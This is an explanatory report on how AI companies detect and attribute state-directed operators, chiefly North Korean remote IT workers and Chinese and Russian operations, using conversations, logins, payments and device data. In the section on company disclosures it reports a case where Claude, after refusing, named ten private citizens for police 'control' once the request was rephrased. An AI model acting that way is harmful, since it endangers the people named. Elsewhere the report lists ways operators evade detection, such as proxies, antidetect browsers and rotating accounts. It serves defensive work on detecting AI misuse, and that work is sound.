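# Detecting state-directed operators behind ordinary-looking AI customer accounts

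## What a state-directed account is and what an AI company can see

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their AI models to almost anyone who opens an account. Some customers hide that they work for a government. They use the models to write propaganda, build hacking or surveillance tools, or do routine work, as North Korean IT workers do in remote jobs they take abroad under other people's names. Since 2024, AI companies have published reports on how their investigators find these people and close their accounts.

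A state-directed account can look ordinary from the outside. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user who mainly asked the chatbot to edit and polish periodic status reports, as many office workers do. But these reports covered "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party, and OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

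The investigators then searched the open internet for a rare hashtag from the status report. They found a small number of posts using it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, alongside memes that OpenAI's models had apparently not made. The most popular meme they found on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI's records contained the plan, the refusal and the status report, but none of these stopped the campaign. Its investigators could judge the campaign's effect only from what was still visible on other companies' sites.

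### Who counts as state-directed

An account is an AI company's record of one customer, with a login attached. People and accounts do not match up one to one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts on Claude, Anthropic's model, and a single account with a randomly generated email address that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Investigators call a set of accounts a cluster when they think one person or group runs them all.

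A state-directed operator is a person who uses an account on a government's orders or payroll. The clearest case is a government employee. For example, Anthropic banned an account that it tied to a municipal cyber police unit in China. The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to query a government surveillance database and produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents.

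A contractor does the same sort of work for a fee. One consultant, probably based in Bamako, used a single Claude subscription to engineer a phone-interception platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Contractors can be hard to tell from employees at a distance. Anthropic thought a contractor, rather than a security agency itself, was behind a Chinese operation to track and recruit Uyghurs in Syria, but only with low confidence, the lowest of the three levels investigators commonly use.

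Volunteers fall outside the definition. People who serve a government's aims, with no proof that the government gave the orders, are usually called state-aligned. Clear examples are scarce in the published cases, perhaps because nobody can prove that an order was never given. The closest may be a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably living in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. One was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group's automated collection of foreign military documents fitted state intelligence priorities, but Anthropic names no government office behind it. Another borderline case is a Russian freelance team that used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team claimed to have money from Russia's Ministry of Defence, which Anthropic could not verify. If the claim was true, the team were contractors rather than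 enthusiasts hoping to make money from their work.

Companies with state ties are the hardest group to classify. One user in China drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, and Anthropic believes the user was associated with a defence manufacturer hoping to sell to the Chinese navy. If so, the user had a private employer and a prospective state customer, but it is unknown whether anyone in government gave an instruction. In another case, Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest Claude's reasoning and train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic attributes that campaign to the company and reports no government order. Under the definition above, it is corporate misconduct, and calling it state-directed would require evidence that nobody has published.

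A user's knowledge is a poor test of whether an account is state-directed. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that a front organisation, the Social Research Center, hired people in Latin America to do research. They apparently did not know that Russians controlled it. If one of them had opened a ChatGPT account for the job, the account would have served a covert Russian operation even though its owner was acting in good faith.

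An account can be linked to a state without being used for harm. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts in biology, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### What the company can see, and where its view stops

An AI company can learn a great deal about a customer because the customer types the work itself into the service. Sign-up produces an email address and often a phone number, and a paid account adds payment details. Each login leaves a time and an IP address, which identifies an internet connection. The company can also see the prompts, the model's answers and any files the customer uploads. When the customer uses an agent, a model that runs commands and edits files by itself, the record can include the code and what happened when it ran.

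Conversations with a chatbot can reveal events that happen far from any computer. Anthropic learned that a weapons group in northern Yemen had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, because the builders returned to Claude within hours to work out what went wrong. Conversations can also reveal who the users are. Three Iranian propaganda teams hid their location behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their institutions and their own roles in conversation. Other operators have exposed themselves by using ChatGPT for paperwork. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that were used to write and edit work reports, which showed how the operators tried to avoid detection. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) describes Russian operatives who used the chatbot to update their bosses.

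Nobody reads all of this. Companies rely on classifiers, which are programs that automatically score requests or conversations for signs of a given kind of misuse. People then review a small part of what the classifiers flag. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The content and the institution behind it worried staff enough that they investigated. The investigation led them to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

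That platform also used a service with zero data retention, meaning the AI company does not keep the customer's prompts and answers. Businesses have legitimate reasons to want this, such as protecting confidential client files, but it leaves investigators with no past conversations to review. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's users kept reaching Anthropic's models through partners with zero data retention.

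Stolen and resold access can also mislead an AI company, which may see the whole conversation but attribute it to the wrong customer. Software usually reaches a model through an API key, a secret code that charges the use to the key's owner. Anyone who steals the key therefore appears to be its owner. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys, mixing the traffic with that of the rightful owners.

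Some resellers sell access to AI models through their own pool of accounts. Chinese services that do this are called transfer stations. The AI company sees only the reseller's sign-up details and payments, and has no separate record of each customer. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, did something similar. By Anthropic's count, it silently passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One of those customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of one targeted person in Chengdu. That user believed Kimi was doing the work and had no Claude account for Anthropic to find.

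The largest gap in what an AI company can see is what happens after the output leaves its platform. Anthropic says of influence operations that its visibility "ends once it's live". OpenAI found accounts, probably in China, drafting flattering consultancy offers to US state officials, but could not establish whether anyone sent the emails. Customers can also move to another model. OpenAI wrote in its October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, that it was increasingly catching people who seemed to use several AI models for one job. The Chinese police reports described models running on local machines, where no outside company can see their use.

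Other businesses have different information about the same person. An employer may have seen their face on a video call and may have their identity papers, an address for the laptop and their finished work, but it usually doesn't have the chat in which they asked a model how to answer the interviewer. A bank must check the person's legal name and sees where the money goes next, which an AI company doesn't, but it knows little about the work that earned the money.

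Social networks can see how widely a post is viewed. In one case OpenAI traced a batch of seven tweets to a single prompt and found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. X's counters showed over 150,000 views for one and 57 for another. Networks also know who runs a page. Facebook's settings for a supposed Argentine news outlet listed administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. But networks usually see an operation only once its content is circulating, whereas an AI company may see it while someone is still building it. This is a good reason for them to share information, and they do. After a lead from Meta, OpenAI began investigating an account, probably Russian, that wrote articles for African news sites.

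### Notice, link, attribute, act

An investigation has four steps: noticing an account, linking it to others, attributing the cluster to a state, and acting on the findings. Success at one step is little evidence of success at the next.

Linking accounts to the same team is hard. Anthropic connected nine accounts to the Russian drone team, and eight of them were used only for ordinary freelance work. An investigator who read everything in those eight would have found nothing about weapons, so content alone could not have linked them to the ninth.

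An AI company can trace an operation to the firm running it and still not learn who sponsored it. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to one shared deployment, then to a single Claude account, and then to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that sells to whoever pays. Many of the articles took the side of the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo in its dispute with Rwanda. Anthropic could not confirm who had paid for them, and found no evidence that any government directed the work.

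Even when a company knows who is behind an account, acting against the account may achieve little. Anthropic knew who the Malian consultant was working for and banned the account. The ban stopped further design work but didn't shut down the surveillance platform, which runs on local machines with local models. The operator of the virologists' platform returned within days of the bans.

A company can also act against an account without attributing it to anyone. Anthropic could not name the entity behind the anti-torpedo proposal, but it banned the account for weapons work and because the user was in China, which violated its supported-regions policy on where customers may use the service. A ban alone is therefore weak evidence that a state was involved.

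### Where the public evidence comes from

Almost everything the public knows about these accounts comes from the companies that closed them. The record effectively begins on 14 February 2024, with Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). They named five hacking groups: Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon from China, Crimson Sandstorm from Iran, Emerald Sleet from North Korea, and Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft ties to a unit of Russian military intelligence. The groups used OpenAI's services for unremarkable tasks, mostly translating, searching public information, finding coding errors and writing basic scripts.

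Microsoft was already tracking over 300 hostile groups, 160 of them working for states, and knew the infrastructure that many of them used. It collected activity from that infrastructure and shared it with OpenAI, which terminated the accounts. Microsoft could attribute the accounts almost as soon as it noticed them because it had already linked the infrastructure to specific groups. This method works well against groups that are already tracked, but it can't detect a new group or a known group using a connection that hasn't been linked to it.

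Regular reports followed. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) extended the work from hacking to propaganda. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025), OpenAI covered suspected fraudulent IT workers and welcomed similar reports from Google and Anthropic. Anthropic published its own reports in March, August and November 2025 and again in September 2026. OpenAI's most recent report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, is dated 8 October 2026.

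Misuse also became more serious over the same period. In 2024 OpenAI judged that its models gave hackers only limited, incremental help. Anthropic's latest cases include a Russian espionage operator whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected.

These reports show that detection sometimes works, but not how often, because they cover only selected cases. Microsoft called its five profiles a sample, and Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes, alongside its cases, how many accounts its investigators examined and cleared or how many innocent customers lost access, and nobody can count the operators the investigators missed.

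The companies also have a stake in the cases they report. Anthropic's section on Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories concerns its commercial rivals, and its section on biology ends by arguing for the kind of restricted access that the company already sells. This doesn't make the cases false, but it is a reason to give more weight to those that outsiders can check. For example, a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner started Anthropic's inquiry into a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic, and the project's reporting independently confirmed the identities of those involved. Admissions that embarrass the company also deserve some extra weight. Anthropic disclosed, for instance, that Claude refused to produce a Chinese police report on suppressing dissent but then named ten private citizens for "control" after the user rephrased the request.

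Much of the evidence is the operators' own description of their work. A junior official who reports to a superior has reason to inflate the numbers, and OpenAI says it can neither prove nor disprove everything its Chinese user claimed. Relying on what operators disclose probably also skews the published cases towards careless ones, since people who name their ministry in a chat or paste in a document with the office's name in the footer are easier to catch. Anthropic makes a similar point about biology, where it regards open malice as often a sign of an unsophisticated user. A careful operator may look like any other customer in the same records.

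## How North Korean remote workers use AI accounts to get and keep jobs

North Korea has thousands of programmers who take remote jobs under other people's names and hand their wages to the state. They work from North Korea itself, China, Russia, and parts of South-East Asia and Africa. The United States and ten allies described the scheme on 31 July 2026 in *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), published by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). According to the alert, the workers send their pay to "parent North Korean agencies", so they are state-directed operators in the strict sense. The Straits Times' *US, allies issue alert to companies over North Korea IT workers* (2026) lists the allies as Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands.

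Published estimates of how much money these workers bring in have risen. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported up to $600 million a year. The latest official estimate is nearly $800 million for 2024, from the U.S. Treasury's March 2026 press release *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (DPRK is the abbreviation of North Korea's official name). Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* cites a United Nations panel's 2023 estimate of 3,000 to 10,000 workers. A figure of 100,000 also circulates, but it includes North Koreans working abroad in sewing factories and on building sites.

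Dividing the Treasury's earnings figure by the panel's worker count gives between $80,000 and about $267,000 per worker per year. The lower number is a believable salary for one remote programmer. The higher one would mean many workers hold several jobs at once, or there are more workers than the panel thought.

### A scheme older than chatbots

In one of the best documented prosecutions, Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona, keeping employers' laptops switched on so that workers overseas could control them remotely. She was a facilitator, someone in another country who lends a covert worker an identity, address, bank account or computer. The scheme ran from October 2020 to October 2023, according to *US Resident Sentenced for Leading $17M North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (Apostol, 2025).

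The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes how North Korean workers used 68 stolen American identities to get jobs at 309 US companies, including a top-five television network, a car maker and an aerospace manufacturer. They also tried to get jobs at two government agencies, mostly without success. The employers sent laptops to the house of Chapman, the woman who was sentenced, and she kept them with notes listing the company and stolen identity for each one. She shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Agents seized more than 90 laptops when they searched the house in October 2023.

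Wages arrived by direct deposit into Chapman's accounts, or as payroll cheques that she forged, and she sent the money overseas. Much of the income was reported to the tax authorities under the names of the people whose identities the workers were using. The scheme made over $17 million, or roughly $55,000 per company. Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850, according to Fortune, or about 1% of the total. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

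This scheme was already two years old when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the workers didn't need a chatbot to get into 309 companies. They have since started using AI in nearly every step.

### Making up an applicant

A worker first needs an identity that will pass a background check. Members of one North Korean cell bought identity documents from brokers on Telegram for $20 to $200 per item, according to *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* by Nisos, an investigations firm. Nisos got this information from a member of the cell who applied for a job there. Working with law enforcement, the firm used the applicant as an unwitting source for several months. Members also vouched for each other's past employment, so an employer who checked a reference could be talking to another member of the cell.

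Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes North Korea's fake IT workers, a group Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet, using a face-swapping app to put workers' faces into stolen identity documents and to make polished portraits for CVs. Sometimes the same portrait, slightly altered, appeared on several CVs. A company that runs a chatbot sees none of this unless the worker uses its image tools.

AI providers can see operators inventing their biographies. Jasper Sleet asked AI services for lists of names that fitted a particular culture, and for ways of building an email address from a name. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes in more detail a large group of accounts that used Claude for fraudulent employment. It includes sample requests, which Anthropic labels as simulated. In one, the user asks which country the name Isabella Martinez comes from, what an Australian phone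 number looks like, and what would be an example of a home location in greater Sydney. In another, the user asks whether the University of Manchester has computer science, then lists a Manchester master's degree in their own background.

A novelist or a programmer who needs made-up customers to test a database might ask the first set of questions. The second set is harder to explain innocently, because people generally know what their own university teaches.

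### Applying in bulk

The operators then apply for far more jobs than most ordinary job-seekers do. Between December 2024 and September 2025, Nisos counted at least 166,893 applications, more than 21,645 interviews and at least 76 job offers from a cell of up to 22 people. That is about 7,600 applications and 3.5 offers per person. About 0.35% of interviews led to an offer, a figure Nisos mistakenly gives as the share of applications. The share of applications that led to an offer was under 0.05%, or about one in 2,200.

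*PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, describes a similar pace. PurpleDelta is the company's name for North Korean IT workers. Some of these workers sent 60 or more applications a day, sometimes applying for the same job under several personas (fake identities with their own histories), and kept spreadsheets of which persona had applied where.

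OpenAI's June 2025 case shows how a few people can write many job applications. The users ran scripts in a loop to turn job descriptions, templates of skills and persona profiles into CVs with consistent work histories, education and references. OpenAI's previous report, four months earlier, described similar users making personas by hand.

OpenAI found two types of operator among these accounts. Core operators ran the automation and wrote what looked like job adverts to recruit contractors in other parts of the world. The probable contractors, some of them apparently in Africa, used ChatGPT to complete applications and to draft messages asking the core operators about their pay and the personas they were applying under. One such message is much stronger evidence than many tailored CVs, because it links someone else's identity to payment for using it.

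Facilitators also use services other than chatbots. *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (Okta, April 2025) describes several of them. Okta provides login systems for other companies, so it could see where people already identified as working for North Korea were signing in. They used services that put the phones, messages and emails of many personas on one screen, software that tests a CV against employers' automatic filters, and AI agents that fill in application forms. They also had accounts on recruiters' platforms. Okta suspects that they could advertise fake jobs there, collect real applicants' CVs and learn which ones the screening software rated highly.

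This last part is a guess, because Okta sees only the logins and infers what the facilitators probably did from what each service offers. Most of these services also have many honest customers, because they are meant for job-seekers tired of being rejected by software. An account on a platform for recruiters is more unusual for someone supposedly looking for work.

### The interview

Recorded Future has the most direct evidence of the interviews because the workers record their own video calls. In the recordings, software transcribes the interviewer's question, and the operator pastes it into ChatGPT and reads out the answer, often word for word even when it is wrong. In the cell that Nisos followed, the answers appeared in a transparent layer on the screen so that the candidate could keep looking at the interviewer. Sometimes an American accomplice attended the interview while the operative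 supplied the technical answers from elsewhere. Microsoft also reports that workers use voice-changing software to hide their accents.

Many of the operators that Recorded Future watched made a custom version of ChatGPT for each persona, often named after the persona, and instructed it to answer in character and keep the backstory consistent. These saved assistants are clearer evidence of deception than pasted interview questions, which can look like practice, because their instructions contain the persona's invented career.

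Using AI for help during a live interview also leaves a recognisable pattern, in which a run of interview questions, phrased as speech, arrives over the length of a call. Genuine candidates can cheat in the same way, and those who rehearse with a chatbot beforehand will produce very similar text, but they have no reason to attend interviews as several different people. Interviews are a small part of the activity an AI company sees. They made up 10% of it in Anthropic's case, counting practice as well as real interviews.

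### Keeping the job

After the offer, the employer usually sends a laptop. The core operators in OpenAI's case used ChatGPT to write text recruiting people in the United States to receive these laptops. They also asked how to make a company laptop appear to be in the country, and had the model help with small programs that move the mouse or keep a computer awake. It is difficult to think of an innocent reason for asking strangers to host an employer's laptop, but an employee secretly spending a month abroad might ask about the location, and a bored one might want a program that moves the mouse.

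Once the operator has a job, the account's activity looks ordinary. Anthropic judged that about 80% of the Claude use in its case was consistent with someone who was already employed. By subject, 61% of the use was frontend development (the part of a website or app that users see), 26% was general programming and scripting, and 3% was backend development. Together, these made up 90% of the use, and any software company's staff might do the same kind of coding with Claude.

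Microsoft gives "help me respond to this email" as an example of a typical request from these workers once they are hired. Many employees type the same thing every day, so neither a classifier nor a human reviewer would find anything suspicious in it. The work is often real, and the employer may be happy with it. The offence is that the employer does not know who is doing the work, and that the wages go to a government under sanctions. The conversation may not mention either fact.

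Some requests look strange coming from an employee. Anthropic's simulated examples include asking how to use Outlook, what a smiling face made of punctuation marks means, and what someone meant by "we had our first picnic of the season". Anthropic concludes from requests like these that the workers do not appear able to write or debug code, or communicate professionally, without Claude.

The claim that these workers couldn't do their jobs without AI is probably too strong. The governments behind the IC3 alert say that the workers often have high-level IT skills, and in one recording that Recorded Future watched, a manager praised an operator's coding. The workers also help each other. In another recording, a contact on Telegram told the operator to pick an easy assignment because the contact would be away. People also often ask chatbots to do things they could do themselves, and Anthropic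 sees only the requests, so it can't tell how the workers would manage alone.

Okta, whose view is closer to Anthropic's, describes minimally skilled workers who may last only weeks or months in a job, which is still profitable if enough of them do it. There are probably both skilled and unskilled workers. If so, the weaker ones leave more evidence, while a good programmer with decent English could hold the same job and leave almost none.

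AI also hides one old warning sign from employers. The IC3 alert lists clumsy, machine-translated language among its warning signs, with the caveat that language models now let North Koreans write convincingly in other languages. The employer sees the polished email, but the AI company still has the draft that the worker pasted in. However, many honest people who work in a second language paste in similar drafts.

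Working for several employers at once is more revealing. Recorded Future describes a session in which an operator interviewed as "Michael Brown" with a physical therapy technology company while the email and Slack of "Patrick", who worked for an AI company, were open on the screen. When interviews for one persona overlapped with meetings for another, the operators tended to skip the meetings.

Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (October 2026) compares how far North Korea's various groups have adopted AI. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft puts Jasper Sleet at the highest of four stages, meaning that the group uses AI throughout its workflow, including to keep multiple fake workers consistent. Microsoft thinks people still direct these operations. An AI account used this way could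 contain code from two employers and emails signed with two names. Freelancers also have several clients, but they normally use one name for all of them.

### Getting the money home, and sometimes stealing

The payment step leaves the least evidence in an AI account. According to the IC3 alert, workers often give the employer a third party's bank account, and the third party forwards the money abroad and keeps a fee. Others ask to be paid in cryptocurrency or through a money transfer service. The AI company normally learns about these arrangements only if someone asks its AI for help with a message about money, as the contractors in OpenAI's case did.

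North Korean workers and their collaborators divide the income and the work in different ways. Recorded Future found adverts offering "tech representatives" in the EU and the US 10–15% of the income in return for opening freelance accounts. Nisos describes three arrangements in the cell it investigated. In one, an American is officially the employee, a North Korean does the work and they divide the salary equally. In another, the North Korean holds the job and does the work. In the third, the North Korean holds the job but someone the cell calls a "bidder" does the work. The third arrangement is a problem for an AI company because the account that contains the coding may belong to a subcontractor who doesn't know that North Korea is involved.

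Some workers also steal from their employers or extort them. The FBI warned about extortion and the theft of company data in January 2025, and the July 2026 alert adds cryptocurrency theft. In the U.S. Treasury's March 2026 statement, Secretary Scott Bessent said the workers "extort businesses for substantial payments". It's unclear how common this is. Okta described several "outlier cases" of espionage or extortion in 2025.

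The IT workers' connection with North Korea's hackers is also unclear. Fortune reports that FBI investigators have found evidence of IT workers sharing information with hackers who have stolen nearly $3 billion in cryptocurrency. In October 2025 a sanctions monitoring team run by several governments reported that hackers sometimes work with teams of IT workers. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) criticises the team for not explaining whether this cooperation is systematic or ad hoc. A former employer's data might therefore reach a hacking unit routinely, or only through chance personal contacts.

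Microsoft describes a second group, Coral Sleet, as part of the same remote-worker activity as Jasper Sleet, but Coral Sleet uses AI very differently. It has used coding tools to write and rewrite malware and to build fake company websites. IntelFusions reports that since April 2026 Coral Sleet has also been planting malicious code in private software repositories, using a process that Microsoft thinks the group very probably built on an AI development platform. An AI company at least has a chance of detecting a request for malware from its text. Neither Anthropic's employment case nor OpenAI's mentions a worker asking for malware or for help with extortion, which is consistent with workers using their accounts mostly for office work.

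### Beyond programming

By August 2026, the same kind of worker was appearing in other jobs. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) covers three investigations by the security company Huntress. In the first, from February, three employees of an Australian healthcare company were posing as Chinese nationals. They kept connecting through the same VPN and proxy service, two of them had similar passports, and the bills they gave as proof of address contained odd wording.

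The second suspect worked at a financial services firm. Huntress found a remote-access device on the employee's machine and, a few days later, hardware that can feed outside video into a call as if it came from a webcam. The third was a sales and marketing employee who had started 13 days before and had apparently taken the identity of someone whose name, date of birth and mugshot law enforcement had posted online after an arrest.

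The evidence of a spread is weaker than the headline suggests, because there are only three cases and Huntress calls the workers suspected. Healthcare companies also hire programmers, and they were not a new target. Recorded Future listed more than 1,100 companies that North Korean workers had applied to in late 2024 and early 2025, and about 10% were in healthcare or biotechnology. The sales job is the clearer departure, and if more workers take such jobs, AI companies will have a harder time detecting them. An investigator may be able to match code in a programmer's account with code in another account, but a salesperson's account contains pitches and polite emails. Huntress identified all three suspects through documents, devices and connections, without evidence from an AI account.

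### Which traces stand out

Honest job-seekers polish their CVs, rehearse interviews, translate emails and apply for many jobs. New employees ask how Outlook works, and immigrants ask what their colleagues' jokes mean. A filter that flagged any of these behaviors would mostly catch the millions of people who have poor English or a new job.

The use of one account for several personas is a much better sign. Careers advisers and recruiters also write CVs for many people, but they don't answer interview questions as several different clients and then do those clients' coding work. However, an operator can remove this trace with a little discipline. Recorded Future found that the workers already keep each persona in its own browser profile. If they also gave each persona its own AI account, each account would look like it belonged to one busy employee, and an investigator would have to link the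 accounts to see the pattern.

Using AI for help during a live interview is weaker evidence of a North Korean operator, because ordinary candidates cheat this way too. It matters more when the account's user already has a job under another name.

Basic questions about a job the user already has are even weaker evidence, because junior staff and people who exaggerated on their CVs ask them too. They count for more when the account also contains the user's claimed work history. Someone who claims years of senior engineering work and then asks how to check whether a common programming language is installed has contradicted their own CV, and the AI company has records of both the claim and the question.

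The strongest traces are text recruiting someone to host an employer's laptop and a contractor's questions about payment for using a persona, since few honest customers would write either. These traces are also the rarest. They come from the scheme's organisers or the people who handle job applications for them, and a worker who only does the job doesn't need to write either.

The AI companies' experience suggests that the operators' daily work reveals little about who they are. Anthropic started from recent public reporting about the scheme and found more accounts through information that other organisations shared privately. It did not discover the accounts by reading them, although Claude had helped the operators invent careers, get through interviews and understand unfamiliar customs such as picnics. OpenAI could see every stage of the scheme, because the operators had tried to use AI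 for all of them, but it said only that their behaviour was consistent with known North Korean schemes. It could not determine their location or nationality.

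## Signals in logins, payments and sign-up details

An AI company that learns little from a customer's conversations still has the customer's account records. These include the network address behind each login, the customer's email, phone number and card, and some information about the device. A program can compare these details across millions of accounts without anyone reading a prompt. Zero data retention usually doesn't prevent this, because it covers only prompts and answers. However, nearly every detail that looks suspicious also appears in ordinary customers' accounts, and operators can change most of these details cheaply.

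### Network addresses

Commercial databases list roughly where each IP address is and whether it belongs to a home, an office or a data centre. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so customers there have to disguise where they are connecting from. To hide their location, the Russian freelancers who wrote drone-swarm software connected through virtual private servers, which are rented computers in a data centre. A researcher planning bird flu experiments did the same, using a server in the United States.

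Plenty of innocent traffic looks the same, because developers run their software on rented servers and many employers send their staff's traffic through a VPN. Knowing which VPN a customer uses helps a little. Analytics Insight's *Fake Recruiters Linked to North Korea Hit 3,100 IPs* reports that one North Korean hacking group used Astrill, a commercial VPN, to manage servers in China that controlled its malware. Recorded Future's *PurpleBravo's Targeting of the IT Software Supply Chain* (2026) found that this group overlaps with the fraudulent IT workers, so an Astrill login on a suspected worker's account is a reason to review it further. But many people in China also use VPNs to reach blocked websites, and an operator can switch to another provider in minutes.

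A residential proxy hides more, because the AI company sees a home IP address. North Korean workers can get the same effect from a laptop farm. If a worker remotely opens a chatbot on an employer's laptop in Arizona, the login comes from a house there, and a location check finds nothing wrong.

An unusually large number of accounts on one home internet connection can still be a warning sign. Agents took more than 90 laptops from Christina Chapman's home. If the workers had used a chatbot through even a third of them, her connection would have carried about 30 accounts in different names. However, a student residence could look similar, and a farm with three laptops would be hard to tell from a family.

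### Email addresses and phone numbers

The bird flu researcher signed up with an automatically generated username at a privacy-focused email provider. A randomly generated address suggests that a program chose it, or that the customer didn't want the account tied to the rest of their life. Many people who dislike spam also want that separation, and some phones and browsers now offer a new address for every sign-up. An operator worried about this signal can get a more normal-looking address for free.

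Phone numbers cost slightly more to replace, and a service can limit how many accounts one number verifies. A number's country does not reliably show where someone is. Iran's propaganda teams verified their accounts with foreign numbers, but migrants, exchange students and business travellers also have foreign numbers.

These costs also matter less to anyone who creates accounts in bulk. Google's May 2026 threat report, which traeai reproduces, describes attackers who use automated pipelines to register accounts, exploit free trials and then switch to new accounts.

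### Payment cards

A payment card should be the hardest of these details to fake, since a bank has issued it to someone. It gives the AI company a country, a name to compare with the account, and a number that may turn up on other accounts. But accounts often share a card for ordinary reasons, such as an employer paying for fifty employees or parents paying for their children's subscriptions. Virtual cards, which have no physical form, appear in Anthropic's fraud cases, but ordinary banks offer them too.

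According to Anthropic, the proxy services that sell Claude in China pay with fake or stolen cards. A stolen card leads investigators to its victim. The bank may eventually reverse the charge, but the operator may have finished using the account by then. A facilitator's card would be worse for investigators, because the cardholder is real, has agreed to the charge and won't dispute it.

Some operators leave no payment record because they use free accounts. One Iranian used free Claude accounts across 16 one-person organisations to build malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran.

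### Devices

When someone opens a website, the browser reveals the operating system, screen size, language, time zone and other settings. The combination is often distinctive enough for a company to recognise the same computer after its owner has changed email and IP address. Matching settings are better evidence than a shared IP address that two accounts have the same operator, but they aren't proof, because people share computers at home and in libraries, and a large employer may issue thousands of laptops with identical settings.

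Operators can also buy "antidetect" browsers, which make one computer look like many. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used them with residential proxies to open accounts in bulk on financial exchanges and online marketplaces.

The North Korean workers whom Recorded Future watched were less careful. They kept each persona in its own browser profile, which separates logins and saved passwords but does little to disguise the computer. A company that compared devices might therefore have linked personas whose names and emails looked unrelated. It is hard to tell how often this works, because AI companies seldom disclose which technical detail linked two accounts.

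### Hours of activity and date of creation

Activity from nine to six Korean time is weak evidence that an account's operator is in Pyongyang, because Seoul and Tokyo share its time zone and have far more paying customers. Activity hours are even less useful for detecting North Korean IT workers with American jobs, who have to be awake for American meetings.

AI agents make hours of activity an even weaker signal, because they can work while their owner sleeps. The hackers in Changsha had thirteen agents collecting documents on a schedule, and some of the hackers' research continued while they were away. An account that is active at four in the morning might also belong to an insomniac, a freelancer with a client overseas or a programmer who left a job running.

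Timing is probably more useful for comparing accounts than for judging a single account. The Bangladeshi propagandist who rotated through 29 Claude accounts would have left a pattern in which one account went quiet as another became active. Breaking up that pattern isn't difficult, but it takes some planning, and people who rotate accounts to get around usage limits are usually in a hurry.

Accounts opened in bulk tend to have creation dates close together. Most of the roughly 250 fake X accounts that promoted the LKM advertising agency's news sites were created in June and July 2025. But genuine customers also sign up in bunches when a new model comes out or a university term begins.

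A new account that immediately does a large amount of work is more unusual, but an operator can avoid this signal by waiting. The Russian drone team opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and didn't start on the swarm until the middle of May. The delay may not have been deliberate, since eight of the nine accounts did only ordinary freelance work, but a filter that looks for new accounts would miss the team either way.

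### How shared details link accounts

A detail that means little on one account can be useful when it appears on two. Investigators look for accounts that share a detail, then count how many other customers share it. If two suspects log in through a mobile network address that 40,000 customers use, the match is very weak evidence of a link. If they are the only customers who have ever used a particular rented server, the same person or group probably runs both accounts.

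Investigators usually want more than one match. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* covers an earlier Anthropic investigation into Chinese AI companies that were harvesting Claude's answers. The investigators compared IP addresses with payment records, looked for the same infrastructure behind different accounts, and compared how the accounts behaved. Payment records make it easy to follow someone who changes IP address every day but keeps using the same card.

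It can be hard to tell how much a match between accounts means. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 report describes three Chinese operations engaged in "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. One user worked for a municipal cyber police unit, another was a police academy student, and the third worked in a local state security bureau. Two of the operations had used the same commercial VPN exit node, the server through which a VPN sends its customers' traffic to the internet.

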